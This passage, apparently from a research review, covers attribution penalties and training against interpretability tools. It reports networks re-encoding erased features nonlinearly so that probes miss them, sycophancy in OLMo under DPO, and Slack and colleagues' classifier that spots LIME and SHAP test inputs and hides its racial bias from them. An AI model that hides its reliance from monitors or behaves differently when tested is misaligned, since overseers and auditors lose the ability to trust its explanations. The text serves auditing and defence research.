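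"Stopped encoding" overstates one of their results. In another Waterbirds experiment, with DINOv2 and the gradient-times-input penalty, the AUROC of newly trained readers fell from 0.98 to 0.84, still far above chance. In a ResNet-50, the background stayed linearly readable throughout. The penalty can remove much of the information, but the amount depends on the network.

### Information that a linear reader misses

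Fel and colleagues also applied the penalties at block 9 of DINOv2, which has further layers above it. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% for gradient times input to 93.8% for shuffle, somewhat below the results at the last layer. The original direction still detected the background with an AUROC of at least 0.98 under every penalty.

Methods that erase a concept from the activations behaved differently. LEACE, for example, edits the activations so that their average is the same with and without the concept, which makes any linear reader useless. Applied at block 9, it reduced the AUROC to 0.44 for the original direction and 0.59 for a new linear reader. A nonlinear reader still scored above 0.98, and linear readers worked again two layers later.

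For example, let the background be $b = 1$ for water and $b = -1$ for land, let the kind of bird be $c = \pm 1$, and let the activation hold the two numbers $c$ and $q = bc$. If both kinds of bird are equally common on each background, both numbers average zero on water and on land, so the difference of means is zero and no linear probe can recover $b$. But $c$ and $q$ are equal on water and opposite on land, so one layer of ReLU neurons can recover $b$ by computing $|c+q| - |c-q|$, which is 2 on water and −2 on land.

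Frequent updates to a direction penalty may therefore lead the network to encode the unwanted feature in a form that a linear reader can't find. Fel and colleagues trained a small network with nonlinear layers and repeatedly recomputed a projection that removed the feature, with one run per setting. When updates were 20 or more steps apart, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time. When they were 10 or fewer steps apart, a linear reader found almost nothing, but the network's accuracy just after a fresh erasure was 80%. The network was still using the feature, since the best possible accuracy was 80.6% with it and 65.2% without it.

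In a five-run version of the experiment, training with updates every 20 steps also produced the nonlinear encoding, after 600 to 800 steps. Developers therefore can't rely on a fixed threshold. A network with a linear readout couldn't use the nonlinear encoding, and its accuracy fell to chance.

These small networks used projections, which are harsher than penalties. The background remained linearly readable under the penalties at block 9, so the Waterbirds results provide no evidence that the penalties caused the same problem.

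### Five levels of checking

A statement that a concept is "still detectable" or "gone" after training means little without saying which detector failed or succeeded. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, each of which relaxes something about the original detector:

| Level | Reader | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original direction or probe, unchanged | Does the detector from before training still work? |
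| 2 | A new linear reader at the same layer | Does some direction at this layer still carry the concept? |
| 3 | A new nonlinear reader at the same layer | Does this layer carry the concept in a form that this kind of reader can find? |
| 4 | A reader at another layer of the same network | Does the network carry the concept elsewhere? |
| 5 | A separate model that sees only the input or output | Can someone detect the concept without using this network's activations? |

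If the first level fails and the second succeeds, the encoding has probably moved to another direction. If the first two fail and the third succeeds, the encoding has become nonlinear. If all three fail, the layer may have lost the information, although a stronger reader might still find it. The fourth level is useful in cases like the background erased at block 9, which linear readers recovered two layers later.

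None of the levels measures how much a network relies on the background. A network that represents the background perfectly but ignores it passes every level, and a developer who uses the plain gradient penalty hopes to get such a network.

Fel and colleagues also study penalties on a monitor's score, which discourage a model from expressing a concept. They find that training directly through the score can badly damage the monitor.

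### Concepts that the network supplies

The researchers then tried to find the spurious concept automatically when detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, and a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. In the training set of 1,152 X-rays, every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did.

They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and kept the 120 features most strongly associated with the label. They showed a language model the X-rays on which each feature was strongest and asked it to score how spurious the feature looked. The high-scoring features included ones for drains, electrode leads and image borders. They used these features to compute up to eight directions to penalise.

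Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without a penalty and 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Several penalties along the automatically found directions matched or exceeded 56.0%. But the test set had only 25 patients in each group, so the standard error at 56% is about 10 points, and the improvement over balanced training could easily be noise.

The method also depended indirectly on drain labels. The researchers built the directions without them, but chose every setting by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and computing that accuracy requires knowing which patients have a drain.

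A second experiment used features of this kind to choose which part of a photograph a classifier should rely on. Fel and colleagues trained two readouts to recognise chainsaws, one to rely on the saw and the other on the surrounding wood. When they covered the wood in the images, the wood readout's score fell by about 75%, and covering the saw hardly changed it. The saw readout's score fell by about 63% when they covered the saw and rose when they covered the wood. Because this test alters the image, it measures what each readout relies on.

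### Sycophancy in a language model

A language model is sycophantic if it agrees with users regardless of what is true. Fel and colleagues measured this by asking a factual multiple-choice question, telling the model that its answer was wrong, and counting how often it changed its answer. They built on a finding by Blank and colleagues (2026) that OLMo 3 became much more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that shows the model pairs of replies and teaches it to prefer the better one.

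The pairs themselves contain little visible flattery, so a developer would have no words to mask. A language model judge found sycophantic replies in fewer than 1% of them, and more often among the rejected replies than the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy detector reduced the behaviour only slightly. A probable cause is that a large model wrote the preferred replies and a much smaller, less sycophantic one wrote the rejected replies, so the student learned the general difference between them.

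Fel and colleagues used 4,706 conversations in which the model, before DPO, first answered correctly and then faced a challenge. It changed its answer 2,217 times and kept it 2,489 times. They computed a direction as the difference between the average activations of these two sets. To check that such directions influence behaviour, they added and subtracted a closely related direction inside the model. This moved the rate of changed answers between 0% and 90%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%.

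The penalty used gradient-times-input attributions of the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers one reply to the other. It was applied after block 17 of 32 during DPO on 124,942 pairs, and the direction was recomputed every 10 steps. The trained model was about as sycophantic as before DPO, yet it kept almost all of the gains on six capability benchmarks. The paper plots the sycophancy rates but does not give the numbers in its text. Models with 13 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Lowering the learning rate or filtering the data also reduced sycophancy, but lost some of the capability gains.

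The sycophancy measure counts changed answers, so a model that had become reluctant to accept any correction would also score well.

Only gradient times input worked this well. The shuffle and noise penalties did about as badly as filtering. Another experiment, which copied blocks from the penalised model into one trained with ordinary DPO, suggests a reason. Five consecutive blocks just below the penalised layer transferred up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and left the benchmark average within 0.6 points. Single blocks above that layer transferred nothing. The change is therefore mostly in the activation that the lower blocks produce and hardly at all in how the upper blocks use it, which gives an advantage to a penalty that the lower blocks can reduce directly.

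The model still represented sycophancy afterwards. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear reader was still perfect. The model re-encoded some of the sycophancy information early in training, but the new component stabilised and remained smaller than the original. These measurements come from a single training run.

### Related methods and objections

Nobody outside Goodfire appears to have replicated these experiments yet, and few other recent studies penalise internal attributions. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) comes closest. It uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the spurious attribute. It multiplies the last layer's activations by that layer's weights to get each internal feature's contribution to each class, then trains the network to make these contributions match within each pair. For a linear last layer, the contributions equal gradient times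 input. The method requires such pairs but no estimate of a direction.

*BiasFlow* (2026) constrains activations directly, with a penalty on their averages over groups of training examples. The method requires labels for the spurious attribute. Adding it to GroupDRO, a training method that focuses on the group with the highest loss, improved results by 12.5 points on CelebA-MB, a set of face photographs, and by 13.3 points on UrbanCars, a set of car images with misleading surroundings. Because the penalty applies to the network's internal representations, these results don't show whether an attribution penalty would have helped.

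The main objection to all such training is that it optimises the network against the tools people use to inspect it. A contributor to *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum discussion that predates the paper, argued that some ways of connecting interpretability to training would make matters worse, and called for a theory to distinguish these from the useful ones. Neel Nanda defended research on the subject in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), but wrote that he would be very surprised if developers of the most advanced models adopted such training soon, partly because they would have to change highly optimised training systems.

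Fel and colleagues accept that the danger is real and argue that researchers can study it, because each kind of re-encoding they observed was visible to a reader at one of the five levels. They don't claim to have found every kind, and they leave open whether detection would work as well in the largest models.

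## What counts as evidence once explanations have been trained on

Suppose a pneumonia classifier's saliency map shows low attribution on the hospital tag. Whether this is good evidence that the classifier ignores the tag depends on how often a classifier that uses the tag would produce the same map. An attribution penalty makes such maps more common, because training rewards low attribution on the tag whether or not the output still depends on it.

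### The likelihood ratio of a clean map

Call a map clean if it gives the marked feature a low score. The strength of a clean map as evidence is its likelihood ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{clean map} \mid \text{no reliance on the feature})}{P(\text{clean map} \mid \text{reliance on the feature})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this ratio multiplies the odds someone gave, before seeing the map, that the model doesn't rely on the feature. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

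| | Clean map if no reliance | Clean map if reliance | Likelihood ratio | Probability of no reliance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map not used in training | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| Map penalised in training | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 51% |

The penalty may well have reduced the model's reliance on the penalized feature even if the likelihood ratio is near 1. A developer who knows the decoy digit results may reasonably start out 80% confident that it did, instead of 50%, and the clean map then raises that to 81%. Nearly all of the developer's confidence comes from earlier experiments with the method.

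A map that still highlights the tag after such training is more informative. With the same invented figures, such a map is twice as likely if the model relies on the tag as if it does not (0.1 against 0.05), so seeing one raises a 50% probability of reliance to 67%.

The 0.9 in the second row matters most, and it depends on the model and the training method. It would be close to zero for a linear score, or for a network whose gradient is guaranteed to stay small between all realistic values of the tag. It could be high for a flexible network with little smoothing and a penalty only at the training points.

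### Changing the feature itself

Better evidence comes from tests that the training objective did not reward the model for passing. The most direct test measures how much the model relies on a feature by changing only that feature. It requires only query access, the ability to send inputs to the model and read its answers, and it needs few queries if the effect is common. If switching gender would change the decision for 5% of applicants, testing 59 randomly chosen applicants gives a 95% chance of finding at least one changed decision, because $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$.

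But a negative result applies only to the feature the tester changed. The test would miss the marital status proxy in the loan example and the smaller scale of the lesions in the photographs with patches.

To change the proxies too, someone has to list them, and some proxies are also legitimate reasons for a decision. Suppose women in the data earn less than men on average. A tester who raises an applicant's income when switching their gender from female to male will see the score change even if the model uses income only to predict repayment. A tester who leaves income alone will miss a model that gives income extra weight because it stands in for gender. The test can measure either effect, but the tester must first decide which counts as reliance on gender.

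The altered input may also be unlike any real one, and a dishonest provider can exploit that.

### Fooling LIME and SHAP with a detector

LIME and SHAP use the model's outputs on altered copies of a record, not its gradients. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that these copies look artificial. When they projected the COMPAS records and LIME's altered copies onto two dimensions, the two groups had clearly different distributions.

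Their deceptive classifier has three parts. The biased part $f$ decides by the sensitive feature alone, so that on COMPAS it assigns a high risk to every African-American defendant and to nobody else. The harmless part $\psi$ decides by something innocuous, such as a random feature that they added to the data. The third part is a detector, a random forest that they trained to tell real records from altered ones. It determines which of the other two parts answers:

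$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector classes } x \text{ as real,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Real defendants therefore get the racist prediction, while LIME and SHAP mostly get the harmless part's answers. Slack and colleagues built a separate version to fool each method. They then measured how often the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first, and how often the deceptive classifier agreed with $f$, on records held out from training.

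| Data and sensitive feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with $f$, LIME version | Agreement with $f$, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit, gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

On two of the datasets, the classifier kept all of its bias and LIME ranked the random feature first every time. The SHAP results are weaker than the success rates suggest. On Communities and Crime, a dataset about crime rates in American towns, a quarter of the predictions no longer matched those of the biased classifier $f$. If the random feature agrees with $f$ half the time by chance, the detector must have mistaken about half of the real records for altered ones, and for those records the classifier really had stopped using race.

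SHAP was also harder to fool when $\psi$ combined two random features. The attack then displaced race in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's rule that the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the scores over several features.

The attack depends on how well the detector works, which Slack and colleagues measured by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect detection. The attack had little effect on LIME until the F1 exceeded about 0.8, and then LIME failed almost completely. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45 but degraded gradually. Classifiers designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those designed to fool SHAP had varying success against LIME.

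Swapping one realistic value for another makes this deception harder, since no detector can separate altered records from real ones if both follow the same distribution. But when another column is a perfect proxy for the feature, changing the feature alone produces a record that is easy to recognise as a test, such as one with gender "female" and marital status "husband". Changing the proxy together with the feature removes that clue.

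Most defences keep the altered records close to real data. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) review three of them in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. Neighborhood SHAP draws its replacement values from records similar to the one it explains. EMaP moves records in directions chosen to preserve the shape of the data. CLIME restricts LIME to alterations that satisfy a set of rules. All three weaken the attack, but CLIME works only with discrete data and needs a human expert to write its rules. Carmichael and Scheirer also doubt whether Neighborhood SHAP keeps the mathematical properties for which people choose SHAP. Researchers were still working on this attack in 2025 (*SHLIME*).

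### Test data that break the correlation

The decoy digits and Waterbirds have test sets designed so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. For ordinary text, researchers have mostly used test data from another source and hoped the spurious correlations would differ there.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, studied classifiers that treat words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as signs of hate speech in any context. They fine-tuned BERT on posts from the social network Gab and penalised the importance of 25 such group names. Their penalty uses differences in output, whereas Ross and colleagues use a gradient. It masks the word, replaces the nearby words with samples from a language model, and squares the average change in the hate speech score. This penalty would still apply to a function that is flat at real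 inputs and rises between them, although the masked sentences are artificial.

The test on shifted data used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the group names, all assumed not to be hate speech.

| Method | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| BERT with the 25 words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty | 66.7 | 90.1% |

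With the strong penalty, recall on the Gab posts, the share of hateful posts that the classifier caught, rose from 66.8% to 69.4%, so calling fewer texts hateful does not explain its gain on the news articles. Its accuracy on the articles also matches that of a model that never sees the 25 words, as one would expect if it had largely stopped relying on them. This evidence is indirect, and replacing one group name with another in the same article would measure reliance on the names themselves.

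Kennedy and colleagues also report that "muslim" fell by 1,855 places in a ranking of words by importance. The penalty minimised that same importance score, so the fall adds little evidence.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated Kennedy and colleagues' experiments with mixed results. When they trained on Gab posts with the weak penalty, accuracy on the news articles rose from 70.5% to 74.6%, but deleting the words raised it to 84.4%. Kennedy and colleagues had also trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, where the strong penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%. In the repetition it fell from 91.9% to 90.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs, so the Stormfront gain is doubtful.

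*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) examined a related kind of training, in which annotators mark the words that should matter and the penalty grows as the model's explanation gets further from their marks. The models were trained on short film reviews and tested on reviews from other sources. A penalty on gradient times input barely changed accuracy on short film reviews (94.2% without the penalty, 94.1% with it), but raised it from 92.1% to 94.6% on Yelp restaurant reviews and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews. With a different measure of distance, accuracy fell to 88.0% on the Yelp reviews and 84.5% on the long film reviews, so the benefit depended on the details of the loss. All these figures are averages of three runs, and the unpenalised model's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

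Their contrast sets are closer to a test of reliance. Someone edits a review just enough to reverse its meaning, and the model passes only if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly. With the same penalty, the share passed rose from 73.9% to 81.5% on film reviews, but barely changed, from 16.8% to 17.5%, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. A pass shows that the model responds to the words that determine the meaning, but not that it ignores everything else, because the edit leaves the irrelevant words unchanged.

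Accuracy on shifted data can improve for reasons unrelated to the marked words. The attribution penalty may act as general smoothing, or it may prevent an occasional bad training run. To rule these out, researchers need to check whether the penalty changed which inputs the model uses.

### Explanations that were not in the loss

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, made this check with explanation methods the penalty had not used. They trained a sentiment classifier with the same kind of marks as Joshi and colleagues. One penalty acted on the attention weights in the network's last layer, which determine how much each word contributes to that layer's output. Others acted on gradient times input or on attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers.

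They then scored every explanation by how well it separated the words people had marked from the rest, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. ALTI and DecompX, two methods that trace information through the whole network, were not used in any loss. "Constrained" means that training had to bring the explanation loss close to its lowest achievable value, whereas the ordinary version only trades it off against the task loss. The last column gives F1 on long film reviews from another source.

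| Penalty | Last-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Last-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Last-layer attention, constrained | 87.6 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 90.6 |
| Attention rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| Gradient times input, constrained | 63.9 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 75.8 |

The penalty on last-layer attention more than doubled the score of the explanation it was applied to but did not change the DecompX score. Scores for individual layers showed that only the last layer had changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the penalty while still using unmarked words in the lower layers, which the penalty did not cover. Average F1 on the other reviews still rose, mostly because fewer of the 15 training runs generalised badly. If the model relied on unmarked words as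 much as before, then better accuracy on shifted data is poor evidence that a penalty has changed what a model relies on.

The constrained penalties on rollout and on gradient times input moved all the explanations towards the human marks. The loss in accuracy suggests that the model really changed, as in the loan example with independent features, though the penalties could instead have fooled every method at once. The study covers one model and one task, and its scores measure agreement with human marks. A model can disagree with those marks without relying on anything spurious.

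A second explanation method adds less evidence if the penalty has altered its results too. Suppose a method gives a clean map for 90% of models that don't rely on the feature. If the penalty doesn't affect the method, and only 10% of models that do rely on the feature get a clean map, the likelihood ratio is 9. If the manipulation carries over and 80% of those models get a clean map, the ratio falls to about 1.1. Manipulation often carried over between methods in the fine-tuning experiments of Heo and colleagues and of Dimanov and colleagues. Agreement among several gradient methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but a clear disagreement, such as that between attention and DecompX, is a useful warning.

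These text studies used classifiers far smaller than current language models. Fel and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy extends this work to larger models and measures behaviour directly.

### The developer and the auditor

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou distinguish cooperative settings, where the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial settings, where their interests conflict. A developer who debugs a model with an attribution penalty is in a cooperative setting, while a regulator who examines a bank's credit model may be in an adversarial one.

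| Resource | Developer in good faith | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Knows which explanations it contained | Depends on what the provider discloses |
| Earlier checkpoints | Can compare reliance before and after the penalty | Provider may refuse to hand them over |
| Data | Can set aside a test with the correlation broken | Needs records that the provider did not choose |
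| Query access | Unlimited | Useful only if test queries get the same treatment as customers' |

The main risk is that the developer accidentally turns an independent test into a training target. Suppose the test wrongly passes 10% of the models that rely on the tag, and the developer trains 20 models with different penalty weights and keeps one that passes. If all 20 rely on the tag and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. A pass that seemed to have a likelihood ratio of 9 then has a ratio barely above 1. In practice the models resemble each other, so the chance would be lower, but the developer should still keep a final test that plays no part in choosing the model.

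Comparing the final model with a checkpoint from before the penalty makes the final test more informative. If swapping the tag changes the output as much after the penalty as before, but the map has gone from bright to dark, the penalty changed only the explanation. For a penalty on internal activations, the five levels of checking that Fel and colleagues describe can then show where the model now encodes the information.

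The auditor first needs to know whether the map was part of the training objective. With the invented figures from the first table, a 10% chance that the provider trained on the explanation lowers the ratio of a clean map from 9 to 5, and a 50% chance lowers it to 1.9. These ratios assume that providers with biased models are no more likely than others to train on explanations. If they are more likely, the ratio is lower still.

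A provider can fairwash without changing the model. Goethals and colleagues point out that it can switch to another explanation method, adjust the method's settings, or rerun a method with a random component until it gives a convenient explanation. In their example, a bank that prefers one demographic group could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the other group would also have done so. One widely used program for such explanations lets the user choose which features may appear in them. An auditor can counter this by computing the explanations independently. The auditor should also choose the comparison data, because Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks that bias SHAP through the records used to estimate it.

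Carmichael and Scheirer designed a test for the kind of switch Slack and colleagues built. It assumes an auditor who can query the model, sees only its final decisions, and has collected some reference records. For each query, the method finds the most similar reference records and checks whether the model's answer agrees with their labels. If disagreement is much more common for altered records than for real ones, the model may be treating the two differently. In their experiments with LIME and SHAP, the method detected the attack and recovered the features the attack had hidden. A model without such a switch might also be flagged if its answers to artificial inputs are erratic. Because the method looks for a switch between two ways of answering, it gives no information about a network whose gradients a penalty has flattened.

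Other results on detection are less encouraging. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, Schneider and colleagues tried to recognise manipulated Grad-CAM maps by comparing them with those of 35 other networks, and concluded that this is difficult without knowledge of the subject matter. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) showed that a remote service can hide its true reasons even if it has to explain each decision, and that users would need an impractically large number of queries to discover this.

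An auditor can avoid part of the problem by looking at decisions the provider has already made about real people. A detector like the one Slack and colleagues used sends real records to the biased part of the model, so these decisions contain the bias. Their biased classifiers gave the favourable outcome to one group and never to the other, so counting outcomes by race or gender would reveal the bias whatever LIME displayed. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because groups can differ in income or other relevant respects. The auditor then has to compare applicants who are alike in everything except the sensitive feature and its proxies.
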